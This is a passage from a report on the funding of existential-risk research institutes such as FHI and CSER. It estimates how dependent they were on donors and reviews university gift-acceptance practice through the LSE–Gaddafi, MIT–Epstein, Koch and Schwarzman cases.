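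*Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy's page on the 2018 award, gives an intermediate figure. As of its last update in January 2021, it put the commitment at $12.25 million, or about £9.4 million at $1.30 to the pound.

| Awards counted | Largest funder | Its share | Index | Equivalent number of equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2016, Sandberg's percentages | Martin School | 60% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
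| 2015–2018, with £6 million of the 2018 award | Open Philanthropy | 75% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 2015–2018, with £9.4 million of the 2018 award | Open Philanthropy | 81% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 2015–2018, with £13.3 million of the 2018 award | Open Philanthropy | 85% | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| Everything above, 2005–2018, with £13.3 million of the 2018 award | Open Philanthropy | 68% | 0.49 | 2.1 |

The rough exchange rates hardly affect these results. When one funder provides 85% of the income, the index stays between 0.72 and 0.75 however the other 15% is divided.

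The highest of the 2015–2018 figures is probably the most accurate, even though the published commitment never reached the maximum. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totalling about $20.4 million (about £15.7 million), slightly more than the £14.9 million in the calculation. The two large awards account for $14.2 million, and the rest paid for young researchers, doctoral students, a biosecurity specialist, administration and a survey of economists.

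Adding up awards also hides their timing. The Future of Life Institute planned to fund projects for up to three years and expected most of them to start by September 2015, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. That money would have been running out just as the 2018 award began. If FHI had spent the European money evenly over five years, it would have had about £0.3 million a year from it, against £4.5 million a year from Open Philanthropy at the full rate. Open Philanthropy would then have provided 94% of the combined amount. The true share was lower because FHI had other funders, including the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, but an average over several years still understates how dependent the institute could be in a single year.

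### How long FHI could have lasted

Open Philanthropy's 2017 page contains the best public figures on FHI's reserves. Before the grant, FHI had about £327,000 that it could spend freely, and it planned to add £1 million. FHI spent about £1 million a year, so if all income had stopped, the old reserve would have lasted about four months and the larger one about sixteen.

Losing only the largest funder would have been less drastic, but nobody has published that funder's share for 2017. If it was half, the old reserve would have covered the gap for about eight months and the new one for 32.

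Open Philanthropy expected the larger reserve to let the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) make job offers without waiting for grant decisions and keep staff on between grants. FHI welcomed the money because it would make the institute less dependent on large academic grants. It did, but it also made FHI dependent on a single foundation instead of several academic funders, each with its own panels.

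A reserve also lasts for less time as an institute grows. If FHI had spent the 2018 award evenly over three years at the full rate, a reserve of £1.327 million would have covered about three and a half months without the award.

### Money that FHI didn't spend

The faculty's limits on hiring kept FHI from ever reaching that rate, and Sandberg doesn't say how much of the award went unspent. If half of the £13.3 million had gone unspent, an index based on spending would have been about 0.61 instead of 0.74.

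Awards are usually more useful than spending for judging a donor's influence, since researchers know how much a donor has promised and may want more. Spending is more useful for working out whose jobs are at risk. The months-of-survival figure can be a badly wrong guide to that risk, because it assumes that an institute can use the money it has. FHI closed while a funder was still willing to support its field and, by Sandberg's account, after years of having more money than it could spend.

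### Who is behind a regranter

A list of funders can mislead if it doesn't trace regranted money to its original source. Sandberg credits FHI's $1.8 million to the Future of Life Institute. The 2015 grant round was funded with $6 million from Musk and $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy, which states that there was no other source. If every project drew on the two in proportion, about $1.5 million of FHI's share came from Musk and $0.3 million from Open Philanthropy. Reassigning the money on that basis raises the index only from 0.74 to 0.75, because the sums were small compared with the 2018 award. The correction could be very large for an institute funded mainly by regranted money.

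Even funders can lose track of where an institute's money comes from. In 2017 Open Philanthropy named the Future of Life Institute among FHI's "other current funders", although some of the Future of Life Institute's money had come from Open Philanthropy. A follow-up published that year, Open Philanthropy (2017), has a section on which projects Open Philanthropy had been responsible for funding, so a donor may not accept that its responsibility is proportional to its share of the funding.

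The same grant round matters to the dispute over *Democratising Risk*, in which a defender of the funder pointed out that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database. But CSER had announced in 2015 that it would share the £1 million grant with FHI, and had named Open Philanthropy and Musk as the funders. CSER had probably spent its part long before 2021, so the defender's conclusion may well have been right. However, the database wouldn't have shown the grant even while CSER was spending it.

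Giving through a regranter does not necessarily remove the original donor's influence either. Musk required the Future of Life Institute to spread his gift evenly over three years, which made it hard to fund shorter projects until Open Philanthropy's money arrived. Open Philanthropy's staff and a technical adviser reviewed first-round applications, and its representatives attended the meeting that settled the final awards. Open Philanthropy's representatives were pleased with the panel's choices but complained of a tension in the relationship, since the Future of Life Institute was asking them for money while advising them on the quality of the proposals.

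Most of the money Open Philanthropy gave came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Oxford's announcement of the 2018 award named both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as donors. Counting them as two independent funders, each providing half the money, would give an index of 0.37, which is half the real figure and lower than the index for the Martin School years.

### A university school with one donor behind it

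The Martin School began with a gift from James Martin, so FHI's early dependence on the School was largely dependence on him, even though the School's 60% looks like university support. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put the gift at £60 million ($100 million), somewhat less than Ough's figure. Martin also took a personal interest in FHI's research and promoted it when he visited Oxford.

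The School's money later came from a wider mix of donors. Martin offered another $50 million if others matched it. Newman (2010) reports in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* that Oxford found 30 donors to give at least $1 million each, including the financier George Soros. FHI secured its second round of School funding in 2011. If half of that round came from the matching donors, which nobody outside the School could easily check, Martin's own share of FHI's listed income was about 43%, not 57%.

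The School seems to have had some independence from its founder, though. It had a director, its own priorities and other institutes to support, and Martin couldn't withdraw money he had already given. A university body like this may protect researchers from a donor's changes of mind if the original gift is large enough to last, but it doesn't protect them from its own decisions.

### Who pays for the posts

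The index weights a pound that supports a professorship the same as one that pays a junior researcher for two years. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that Bostrom's own work already had funding, and FHI planned to put some of the grant into reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. These new hires were the most exposed to the donor. CHAI could have the same index as FHI and still be less fragile, because its professors have regular university jobs.

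Another measure of dependence is how many posts the host would keep if every outside grant ended. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists research associates and project managers at CSER, as well as an assistant professor, a post that universities usually pay for themselves.

Host universities also contribute in less visible ways. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants capped overheads (the charge for buildings and administration) at 15%. A university whose real costs were higher had to cover the difference, and that subsidy would not appear in any list of donors.

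### CSER's mix

CSER has disclosed more about who its funders were than about how much they gave. The two sponsors who followed Tallinn were Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to the effective altruist group 80,000 Hours, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund for start-ups in New York. CSER gave no sums when it announced their support.

Foundations became more important once the research began. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A month later the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which draws on the fortune of the late investor John Templeton, began funding a three-year project called *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. It then awarded $1,606,435 for a successor project, *A Science of Global Risk*, which ran from December 2019 to November 2022 and overlapped with the Isaac Newton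 Trust's five-year grant.

These records are too incomplete for an index, but they allow a guess. The second Templeton grant was worth about £400,000 a year. CSER reports a full-time team of fourteen. Assuming each person cost £60,000 a year, the payroll was £840,000, and Templeton could have been paying for about half of it, though some of the grant may have gone to collaborators elsewhere. If the largest donor's share is 50%, the index is between 0.25 and 0.5, compared with 0.59 or more for FHI under Open Philanthropy. Despite the uncertainty, CSER seems to have used technology donors mainly to get started and then found a wider range of supporters than FHI did, though none of them gave on Open Philanthropy's scale.

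The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) doesn't show in its own documents how much it depends on its donors. *Support us* thanks its benefactors "amongst others", so the list is incomplete, and it gives no amounts. The University of Cambridge's donation page for the centre explains how to give but doesn't list who has given. CSER has published a version of its six-monthly report to its management board, which covers policy work, recruitment, workshops and publications but has no heading for finance.

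### What an outsider can find out

An outsider can fill in part of the following table for most institutes.

| Entry | Where to look | Usually public? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of funders | Institute's website, press notices | Foundations yes, individuals sometimes |
| Amount and dates of each award | Funders' grant databases | Foundations and public funders yes, individuals rarely |
| Original donor behind a regranter | The regranter's announcements | Sometimes |
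| Institute's yearly income and spending | Funders' write-ups, annual reports | Rarely |
| Award money still unspent | The host's internal accounts | Almost never |
| Unrestricted reserves | Funders' write-ups | Almost never |
| Source of pay for each post | Job adverts, staff pages | Rarely |

The first three rows are enough to estimate the largest share and the index. Calculating months of survival or the number of people who would lose their jobs requires the other rows. Public records can also conflict. The Oxford Martin School gives 2012 as the end of its direct funding for FHI on one page and 2015 in its 2018 notice, while Sandberg's figures run to 2014.

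The gaps are partly due to the institutes' legal status. An independent charity in England has to file accounts. For example, the Charity Commission's register entry *Center on Long-Term Risk*, for a small charity concerned with emerging technology, has downloadable accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024. An institute inside a university doesn't file its own accounts, and its money is counted in the university's totals. FHI's reserves became public because its donor published them, and Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's early income came out only after the institute had closed.

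## Deciding whether to accept a gift

The best time to check a donor is before asking them for money. Once a professor has secured a promise of money, refusing it embarrasses everyone involved, and the university's checks can easily become a search for reasons to accept. Durham University's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2022) requires staff to look into anyone able to give more than £100,000 before approaching them.

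### The order of the checks

Staff start by finding out whose money it is and how that person came by it. If a company, foundation or regranter is making the payment, staff may have to find out who supplied the money. One test in the *Ethical Guidelines for the Acceptance of Gifts and Donations* of Murray Edwards College, Cambridge, is whether the apparent donor is really an agent for someone undisclosed. No rule fixes how far back to look. Woolf (2011), a former Lord Chief Justice of England, recommends common sense in *An inquiry into the LSE's links with Libya*. Staff usually don't need to trace the money of an old and famous foundation such as the Wellcome Trust, but they may need to for a newer one.

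The university next checks whether the money is legal and how the donor has behaved. The donor's conduct can be a reason to refuse even when the money is legal. A search on any very rich person will turn up gossip, and CASE's *Ethical Principles Behind the Acceptance of Gifts in Europe*, guidance from an association of university fundraisers, advises universities to separate rumour from confirmed fact.

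Staff then compare the gift's purpose with the university's goals and look for conflicts of interest on both sides. The donor may stand to profit from the research. Someone at the university may have a job, a friendship or a seat on the donor's board that makes it hard to refuse the gift.

Harm to reputation needs weighing separately because one institute gets the money, but the whole university shares the embarrassment and other departments may lose donors. Woolf found that universities and charities commonly refuse gifts because of the risk to their reputation, illegality, unreasonable conditions, or conflicts between the donor's activities and the institution's aims. He also warned against excessive caution. Philanthropists resent rejection, and he thought universities should turn them down only in the minority of cases with real grounds.

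The decision should go to people who neither raised the money nor will spend it. Durham gives it to the chair of its ethics committee and two lay members of its governing council. The University of Leicester's *Philanthropic Gift Acceptance Policy* requires decision-makers whose own work the gift would fund to declare this and withdraw.

Whoever decides should write down what they knew, what objections they heard and why they accepted or refused the gift. Woolf argues that nobody should criticise a university for lawfully accepting a gift if it investigated properly and reached one of the decisions reasonably open to it. Without a record made at the time, the university will struggle to show that it met those conditions.

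The record should also list the events that will reopen the decision, such as a criminal charge against the donor, a change in where the money comes from, a request to extend the gift or a proposal to name something after the donor. Leicester can reconsider a past decision at any time, but this is of limited use unless the gift agreement lets the university withdraw from the gift.

### How Oxford and Cambridge decide

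Oxford and Cambridge both send difficult gifts to a standing committee, but the committees' powers differ. University of Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009, last amended August 2024) and University of Cambridge's *Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs* (revised March 2024) set out those powers. In the table, "Council" means the university's main governing body, and the Vice-Chancellor is the head of the university.

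| | Oxford | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts the committee considers | Any that staff refer to it; the regulations set no minimum | Those over £4 million, or likely to arouse significant public interest |
| Power over gifts | Decides, and may pass a case up to Council | Advises the Vice-Chancellor |
| Chair for gifts | An external member of Council, or a head of college who sits on it | Normally an external member of Council |
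| Other members | Up to two outsiders, a representative of the colleges, five academics or senior staff | The Vice-Chancellor, six more members of Council (one a student), two others who are usually heads of department |
| Reports | Yearly to Council | Minutes to Council, and a yearly report to the Audit Committee |

Cambridge's threshold is now £4 million, but it used to be much lower. Under a notice by the University of Cambridge (2001), the Vice-Chancellor took advice on any gift over £1 million. If FHI had been at Cambridge, the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy promised it would have gone to the committee under the current threshold, but the £1.6 million it received from Open Philanthropy in 2017 would have been too small to go there automatically. CSER's second Templeton grant was about a third of the threshold. Gifts of that size reach the committee only if somebody, such as Cambridge's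 fundraising office, refers them as likely to arouse public interest. Under the University of Nottingham's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2020), the committee sees gifts worth £100,000 or more in total.

The size of a gift is a poor guide to its risk. The two gifts that did most to make universities rewrite their rules, from Saif al-Islam Gaddafi's foundation and from Jeffrey Epstein, were both well below £4 million. At Cambridge, gifts of that size would have raised concern only if someone had recognised the donor's name.

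According to its *Donations and research funding* page, the University of Oxford will not take money that would influence its decisions, interfere with teaching and research, harm its reputation or involve it in anything illegal or unethical. Its examples include the proceeds of crime, money laundering, bribes and links to terrorism. It generally refuses funders who are active in the tobacco industry. Fossil-fuel companies can give, and *Guidance for accepting University research funding and donations related to fossil fuels* (2022) puts their research funding at about £3 million a year and their donations at about £2 million. The committee that reviews this funding considers what the money is for and whether the company has a credible plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050. The published criteria have no similar test for companies that build AI.

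Cambridge's committee mainly considers reputational risk, though it may also consider ethics. It leaves the risks of the research to other university bodies. For example, if a donor offered money for work on dangerous pathogens, the committee would assess the donor, and another body would assess the risks of the experiments.

Oxford also has a rule for money that arrives through an intermediary, such as a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants that a charity formally makes). The committee's chair and the university's chief fundraiser must both know the donor's identity and find it acceptable. It is less clear how this applies to a regranter that pools several people's money and picks the recipients itself, because Oxford could reasonably treat the regranter as the donor.

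The committees report to their universities, not to the public. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, calls the university's process opaque and notes that some very large donors stay anonymous. In one dispute, Oxford disclosed only that a gift to its Nizami Ganjavi Centre came from Azerbaijan and that the donor was a successful businessperson. The university told Cherwell that the committee had known the donor's name and approved the gift. According to openDemocracy, Oxford went to court to keep the rest secret. In response to academics who wanted more accountability, an Oxford spokesperson told Cherwell that donors have no influence over how research is done and that the committee is robust and independent. Outsiders cannot check these claims without knowing the donors' names and the committee's reasons.

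### The London School of Economics and the Gaddafi foundation

In December 2008 David Held, co-director of a research centre at the London School of Economics (LSE), asked Saif Gaddafi for money. Saif, a son of Libya's ruler, Colonel Muammar Gaddafi, had received an LSE doctorate about six weeks earlier, and many people in Britain hoped he would reform Libya. He promised £1.5 million over five years from a foundation he chaired. The gift became a scandal after an uprising against his father began in February 2011. The LSE's director, Howard Davies, resigned, and the school asked Woolf to investigate. It had by then received £300,000, according to BBC News' *LSE criticised for links with Gaddafi regime in Libya*.

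In March 2009 the LSE's Development Committee, a group of donors and former students who helped with fundraising, backed the gift from Saif Gaddafi's foundation but rightly required the school to find out where the foundation got its income. The fundraising office had already written a note that answered much of this. About 25 million of the foundation's 27 million Libyan dinars came from the Islamic Call Society, which Colonel Gaddafi had set up, and the foundation's future depended entirely on Saif. Neither the committee nor the LSE's governing council saw the note.

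Held told Woolf that he wouldn't have accepted money from the Libyan state, so Saif's assurance that private companies would pay mattered a great deal. Saif first named BP, Shell and British Gas. Nobody at the LSE checked with them. When Woolf did, he learned that BP's adviser had ignored Saif's request, Shell had refused to contribute to the foundation, and British Gas denied any involvement. The chairman of the LSE's council also chaired BP, but nobody told him that Saif had named the company.

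The council approved the gift in June 2009 after hearing Held speak. Members had no papers on it, and the agenda listed only a briefing on "proposed major donations". They reconsidered it in October, after Scotland's release of Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, the Libyan convicted of the Lockerbie bombing, had made links with Libya more controversial. By then Saif's assistant had supplied the names of three different companies, all doing business in Libya or bidding for it. The fundraising office's research indicated that one had been convicted of paying bribes to win contracts. The three had supposedly pledged £900,000, which left £600,000 with no known source. The council confirmed the gift without learning about the bribery, the change of companies or the unexplained £600,000.

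Woolf never established who was paying. He thought private sponsors should have worried the LSE more than they reassured it, because a foreign contractor had no obvious reason to support a London research centre through the son of Libya's ruler, except to win his favour. The foundation's "United Nations accredited" status was no reassurance either, because it meant only that the foundation was associated with the UN's public information department, whose most demanding condition for association was a set of audited accounts.

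Fred Halliday, the LSE's leading authority on the Arab world, had told it much of this in writing. He called the foundation's independence from the state a legal fiction and predicted that its money would come from firms seeking contracts. Held, relying mainly on George Joffé of Cambridge, gave the council the impression that other experts disagreed. Joffé told Woolf that he had warned Held of the risks of any association with Libya and said that he would not have taken the money himself. But he had also thought there was little point in rejecting the gift and causing unnecessary offence, since the council had already approved it.

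Held presented the case at both meetings, although his centre was to receive the money and he had joined the foundation's board five days after the council's first vote. A rule like Leicester's might not have stopped him, because it applies to decision-makers and Held was only briefing them. Such rules also need to cover whoever prepares or presents the case.

The fundraisers were more cautious than the academics and considered the gift too controversial. Their director would have refused it but didn't press the point hard enough. Davies had served as the British prime minister's economic envoy to Libya and joined the advisory board of its state investment fund, but he insisted that he wouldn't have been embarrassed to say no. Woolf assigned the main responsibility to Davies and a smaller share to Held and two administrators, but concluded that all of them had acted in what they saw as the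 LSE's best interests. Held disputed his share, saying that he had followed the fundraisers' advice on what to tell the council and that the managers were responsible for the rest.

Woolf believed that the council would have refused the gift if it had known all the facts. He also acknowledged that if Saif had become a reformer, people might have praised the LSE and nobody would have held an inquiry. The checks would have been just as poor, which is a good reason to judge such decisions by the quality of the checks and not by what the donor later does.

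The timing also did damage. Saif signed the gift agreement on the day of his graduation ceremony, which encouraged the suspicion that he had bought his degree. According to Times Higher Education's *LSE's 'mistakes were legion' in Libyan dealings, Woolf finds*, a separate University of London investigation didn't find enough evidence of ghostwriting to withdraw the doctorate. The LSE had technically kept to its unwritten rule against gifts from current students. The University of Oxford's written *Policy Governing Gifts from Families of Current and Prospective students* bars gifts of £500 or more from current students and requires a committee to approve any from their close relatives.

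A smaller episode shows why the decision to review a gift should depend on the donor and not just the amount. In October 2009 the council resolved that the school should monitor its Libyan links carefully. A year later the foundation promised about £23,000 more, which never arrived. The fundraising office could approve the gift on its own because it was under £100,000.

The LSE's interim director, Rees (2011), confirmed in *Gaddafi affair shows we must be clear and robust about ethics* that the LSE had accepted all of Woolf's recommendations. These included a written policy on donations, written responsibilities for everyone involved and a requirement that academics tell the fundraising office promptly about any potential gift.

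### Epstein's gifts to MIT and Harvard

Senior administrators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) knew who Jeffrey Epstein was when they accepted his money. Epstein was a financier who was convicted of sex crimes in 2008 and died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020), written by lawyers MIT had hired to investigate, counted ten gifts totaling $850,000 between 2002 and 2017. MIT received $750,000 of that after his conviction, according to the Associated Press article *Epstein gave $850,000 to MIT, visited 9 times, report finds* (2020).

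According to MIT Technology Review, Epstein's gifts to MIT went to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research; Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab; and Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering. Epstein made only one of the gifts before his conviction, $100,000 for Minsky's work in 2002, when a background check would not have found a criminal record.

In 2012 Epstein sent two gifts of $50,000 for Lloyd's work, to test whether MIT would still take his money. MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020) reports that the lawyers concluded Lloyd had "purposefully failed" to tell administrators about the gifts. A faculty panel later decided that Lloyd hadn't tried to hide the donor's name, but should have told MIT what he knew about Epstein's record. According to MIT News, Lloyd had also accepted a personal gift of $60,000 from Epstein in 2005 or 2006 without reporting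 it. A requirement to declare personal gifts from donors would have covered that payment, though it would depend on people complying.

Three vice presidents, including the head of fundraising, learned of Epstein's gifts and his conviction and let MIT accept the money on condition that the gifts be anonymous and that Epstein not publicise them. The lawyers found that MIT's president had played no part in approving the gifts. They described serious mistakes of judgement but couldn't say that anyone had broken MIT's policy on controversial donors, because it didn't have one, according to WBUR's *3 MIT vice presidents knew of Jeffrey Epstein donations* (2020). MIT was writing one by the time the report came out, according to WGBH's *MIT report details significant errors in judgment* (2020).

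The administrators wanted the gifts to be anonymous so that Epstein couldn't use MIT's name, but anonymity also hid them from colleagues who might have objected. It didn't keep Epstein away from the campus, which he visited at least nine times. He also claimed to have arranged anonymous gifts to MIT from Bill Gates and the investor Leon Black, but *Goodwin Procter report says senior members of MIT's administration approved Epstein's donations* (The Tech, 2020) reports that the lawyers found no evidence that he had. The gifts averaged $85,000, but investigating them took four months, 73 interviews and more than 610,000 documents.

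Harvard's own report, published in May 2020, found that it had accepted about $9.1 million from Epstein between 1998 and 2008, most of it for a programme that applied mathematics to evolution. After Epstein's conviction, Harvard's president ruled out further gifts. But Epstein still visited the programme's offices more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018, and could go on presenting himself as a friend of its scientists. A university that turns down a donor because of that person's conduct also needs to decide whether to allow visits and honorary titles.

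From late 2025 the US Justice Department and a House committee released large numbers of further documents about Epstein. The documents name scientists, including some who worked on AI. Epstein wrote to a great many people and talked about many more, so being named is not proof of wrongdoing. A gift committee that finds a name in the files has reason to ask what the person did, when, and what they knew about Epstein's crimes at the time.

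### Whether to put tainted money to good use

One argument for accepting tainted money is that if the university refuses it, the wrongdoer keeps the money and nobody does the research. Shakeshaft's *The expectations of benefactors and a responsibility to endow* draws on the sermons of Augustine to make a more general argument about Cambridge, that seeking wealth to sustain a university benefits many people and is a lasting responsibility. If so, refusing a gift harms the researchers and students it would have supported.

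This argument is much weaker when the money belongs to somebody else. If a donor stole it, the victims have a better claim to it than any research institute. Recipients of grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced this problem after it collapsed in 2022.

The opposing argument is that the university is selling its good name, whatever it does with the money. ProMarket, a publication on economics and politics, treats the MIT report as a lesson in how rich criminals use respected institutions to whitewash their reputations. A donor can use that respectability to win the trust of people he may go on to harm, who had no say in whether the university accepted his gift. He may also pay little for it. The nine gifts that MIT accepted after Epstein's conviction averaged about $83,000, much less than the yearly cost of a senior researcher.

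Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a friend of Ito's, proposed a way round this in an essay in September 2019. He distinguished people who had made their money by doing harm from criminals whose wealth had nothing to do with their crimes. If a university took money from the second group, he argued, it should do so only anonymously, because a secret gift can't improve the donor's reputation. Lessig therefore thought MIT's secrecy, which many people saw as the worst part of the affair, was the one thing in the arrangement's favour. He still concluded that accepting Epstein's money had been a mistake, because the secret was likely to come out and would then hurt people who had suffered abuse.

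Critics replied that keeping a gift secret frustrates the donor but also protects the university, because students, staff and victims can't object to a gift they don't know about. MIT's experience suggests another problem, which is that the people spending the money usually know who the anonymous donor is, and he may want their company and attention. Epstein got his campus visits without public recognition.

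A university could try to meet Lessig's purpose by forbidding the donor to mention the gift and hiding the donor's name from the researchers as well. But researchers can't declare a conflict of interest involving somebody they can't identify, and readers can't take it into account. That may matter little in a field where the donor has nothing at stake, but an institute that publishes on the dangers of AI may be writing about companies that its donors partly own. Under Oxford's arrangement, a committee knows the donor's name but the public doesn't. This may keep out criminals, but readers can't judge whether the donor had an interest in the findings. An existential-risk institute would do better to turn down a gift that it can't acknowledge in public.

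## Terms in a gift agreement that protect research

Once a university decides to accept a donation, the gift agreement determines how much say the donor gets. Most terms that protect researchers have a drawback, usually that the donor gives less or commits for a shorter time. Few agreements for existential-risk institutes are public, so the clearest examples come from gifts for other subjects.

### Purpose

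A broadly worded purpose lets an institute change its research as its field changes. In 2026 the hedge fund manager Christopher Rokos gave £130 million through a new charitable trust for a school of government at Cambridge. Open Charities' *The Rokos School Of Government Charitable Trust* states that the trust's legal purpose is to advance education by supporting the school, including its premises, teaching, research and students. The school could replace its whole research programme without breaching those terms, but the trust can't spend the money on the rest of the university.

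A narrow purpose gives the donor more certainty but causes trouble if the funded activity ends. *Report Finds Little Recourse for Donors* (Moody, 2026) describes a $1.8 million gift to Dartmouth College for the upkeep of its golf course. Dartmouth later closed the course and redirected the remaining money, over the objections of the donor's estate.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift to FHI fell between these extremes. Sandberg calls the funding unrestricted, but Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists three subjects: advanced AI, biosecurity, and macrostrategy (the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future). The largest sums were for a training programme and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. FHI had a lot of freedom within those subjects, though less than "unrestricted" implies.

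A university may promise less than a donor assumes. In its Donor Charter, the University of Oxford (2024) says it will "endeavour to apply" a restricted gift to its original purpose. In an earlier version, it promised to apply the gift to that purpose. Both versions allow for changes in the university's academic priorities, and Oxford promises to discuss other uses with the donor. An institute has as much reason as its donor to want firmer wording in the agreement, because the university might lose interest in the institute.

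Oxford also charges 2.5% of each new gift, capped at £250,000, to pay for fundraising and alumni relations. On a gift the size of FHI's 2017 grant, that would be about £40,000, so the agreement's budget should allow for it.

### Appointments

The Charles Koch Foundation, the charity of an American industrialist who favours minimal regulation of business, has given universities hundreds of millions of dollars. Its older contracts are the best-known examples of donors taking part in hiring. Under agreements from 2007 and 2009 with George Mason University in Virginia, the foundation chose two of the five members of a committee that evaluated candidates for a professorship. Inside Philanthropy's *Not Just Koch Money* reports that advisory boards also gave the foundation influence over how the university assessed professors' performance.

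*Examples of Koch demanding undue influence* (2016), a critical briefing, describes a 2008 agreement between the Koch foundation and Florida State University. The university's faculty senate found that an advisory committee chosen by the foundation could veto appointments. The foundation also had direct influence over courses, graduate fellowships and a new certificate programme.

In *An open letter to our current and future university partners* (2018), the Charles Koch Foundation replied that the George Mason agreements had only let it help recommend candidates, who then went through the usual hiring procedure, and that the faculty rejected some of them. It said it had never used its option to review candidates at Florida State, and that many universities gave donors similar rights at the time. It had since dropped the clauses as unnecessary and easy to misrepresent.

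The faculty's power to reject candidates is a safeguard, but it doesn't help candidates whose names never reach the faculty. The foundation held two of the five votes, so it needed only one ally to keep someone off the list. Ángel Cabrera, who became George Mason's president after the university signed the agreements, said they fell short of the academic independence he expected.

*From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence*, a study of 72 of the foundation's agreements from 1990 to 2024, partly supports the foundation's claim to have changed. Most contracts signed up to 2013 let donors sit on hiring committees. Later ones used standard wording that respected academic freedom, but they often paid for a named person to direct the centre. If the foundation could decide whether to fund that person, it could influence the appointment without a vote.

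Funding a named person isn't always a way round the rules. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes funding for FHI to hire Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, and the 2018 gift paid for a programme under the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. It matters who suggested the person and whether the money stops if that person leaves. An agreement that funds a post and lets the university fill it avoids both questions, but the donor has to accept the risk of a disappointing appointment.

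Noel Healy of Salem State University and colleagues argued in a 2026 article in *Energy Research & Social Science* that the problem extends well beyond one foundation. Mother Jones cites their figure of more than $700 million given by six fossil-fuel companies to American universities between 2010 and 2020. Some of that money came with agreements that gave outsiders control over hiring and curricula. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such terms are.

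Healy and colleagues want universities to disclose gifts and let faculty committees reject them. "Transparency lets you see the deal, but it doesn't let you stop it," Healy said. A faculty veto suits a university where the danger comes from donors, but FHI had bad relations with its own faculty, and a veto could have let unsympathetic colleagues cut off its funding.

### Publication

Cambridge has published the academic-freedom clause from the Rokos agreement. According to the university's *Rokos School of Government additional information*, the donor, his foundation and the trust have no rights over intellectual property, data or publication. They may not control academic decisions, including course content, and Cambridge's procedures govern appointments and admissions.

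The clause has two weak points. It forbids "undue influence" but explains the phrase only through examples, and those examples apply "save as provided in this Agreement". That exception may be harmless, perhaps covering the founding professorship, but the clause alone is not enough to tell whether it is.

For an institute that publishes on contested risks, the important term is that researchers needn't show the donor their drafts. Even if the donor has only 30 days to comment and can't change anything, researchers know the donor will read the paper before it is final. The drawback is that a donor with useful technical knowledge can't correct mistakes early unless researchers ask for comments. A company that supplies confidential data has a better reason to see a draft, but the agreement can limit its review to checking for that data.

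### Seats on boards

A donor on a board can have influence without a veto, because the other members know the donor may pay for the next project. David Koch gave MIT more than $185 million and was a lifetime member of its highest governing body. That isn't evidence that he interfered with research there, and the MIT Energy Initiative says its funders have no control over the content or findings of its reports.

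The donor's representatives sit on the Rokos trust, which is separate from the school. *Record-breaking donation enables Cambridge University to establish the Rokos School of Government* names Rokos's two choices as trustees: Christos Nifadopoulos, the chief legal officer of his investment firm, and Elisabeth Kendall, a friend who heads a Cambridge college. The university nominated other trustees, including two pro-vice-chancellors.

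According to the *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Faculty* (Cambridge University Reporter, 2026), the trustees must invest the money in the university's endowment fund and give the school a yearly grant to cover its costs. These duties leave them much less discretion than an ordinary foundation has. But they may still have to decide which costs are reasonable, and academics were uneasy about that.

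In a debate recorded in Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of Discussion* (2026), G. P. Allen warned that trustees could use their "financial muscle" to influence the school's academic direction. Stephen Cowley asked why the money needed to go through a trust. He said Cambridge took eight years to fill a chair named after Stephen Hawking that was partly funded through a similar trust, and he thought the arrangement might have contributed to the delay. Both asked the university to publish the trust deed, as it had for the Hawking chair. Nifadopoulos, who had overseen the negotiations for Rokos, praised Cambridge's care and its commitment to academic freedom.

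### Naming and the Schwarzman gift

Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million in 2019 for a humanities building, then added £25 million in 2022 and £10 million in 2023. The building houses seven faculties and a new Institute for Ethics in AI, which belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's former host. *Back to the Future* (Fooks, 2026) describes his name above the door and his portrait by an entrance. Oxford gives him the title of patron.

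Objections began almost at once. In an open letter, 27 Oxford academics argued that the money came from exploiting vulnerable people. A UN report had already criticised Blackstone's part in the global housing crisis. Blackstone calls much of the reporting inaccurate and says it has committed about £4 billion to affordable homes in Britain. Cherwell reported that Oxford refused to give the students' union the documents from its checks on Schwarzman.

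Oxford told Cherwell in 2019 that gifts should not influence academic freedom or content, and that the Schwarzman gift was no exception. In Cherwell's *Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens* (2025), a spokesperson gave the university's usual assurance that donors don't influence research, including its conclusions. These are clear assurances about findings, but the critics' main complaints concern the source of the money and the secrecy of the checks.

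The assurances don't cover the decision to create an institute for AI ethics. Fooks considers Schwarzman unusually involved in what he funds, and says he brusquely dismissed a list of projects Yale had offered him. Fooks also says that Oxford's vice-chancellor had approached Schwarzman but was surprised by the scale of his proposal. A Blackstone spokesperson described the building as a major unmet need at Oxford. Both accounts could be accurate, since a donor can meet a university's need and still affect which subjects get new posts.

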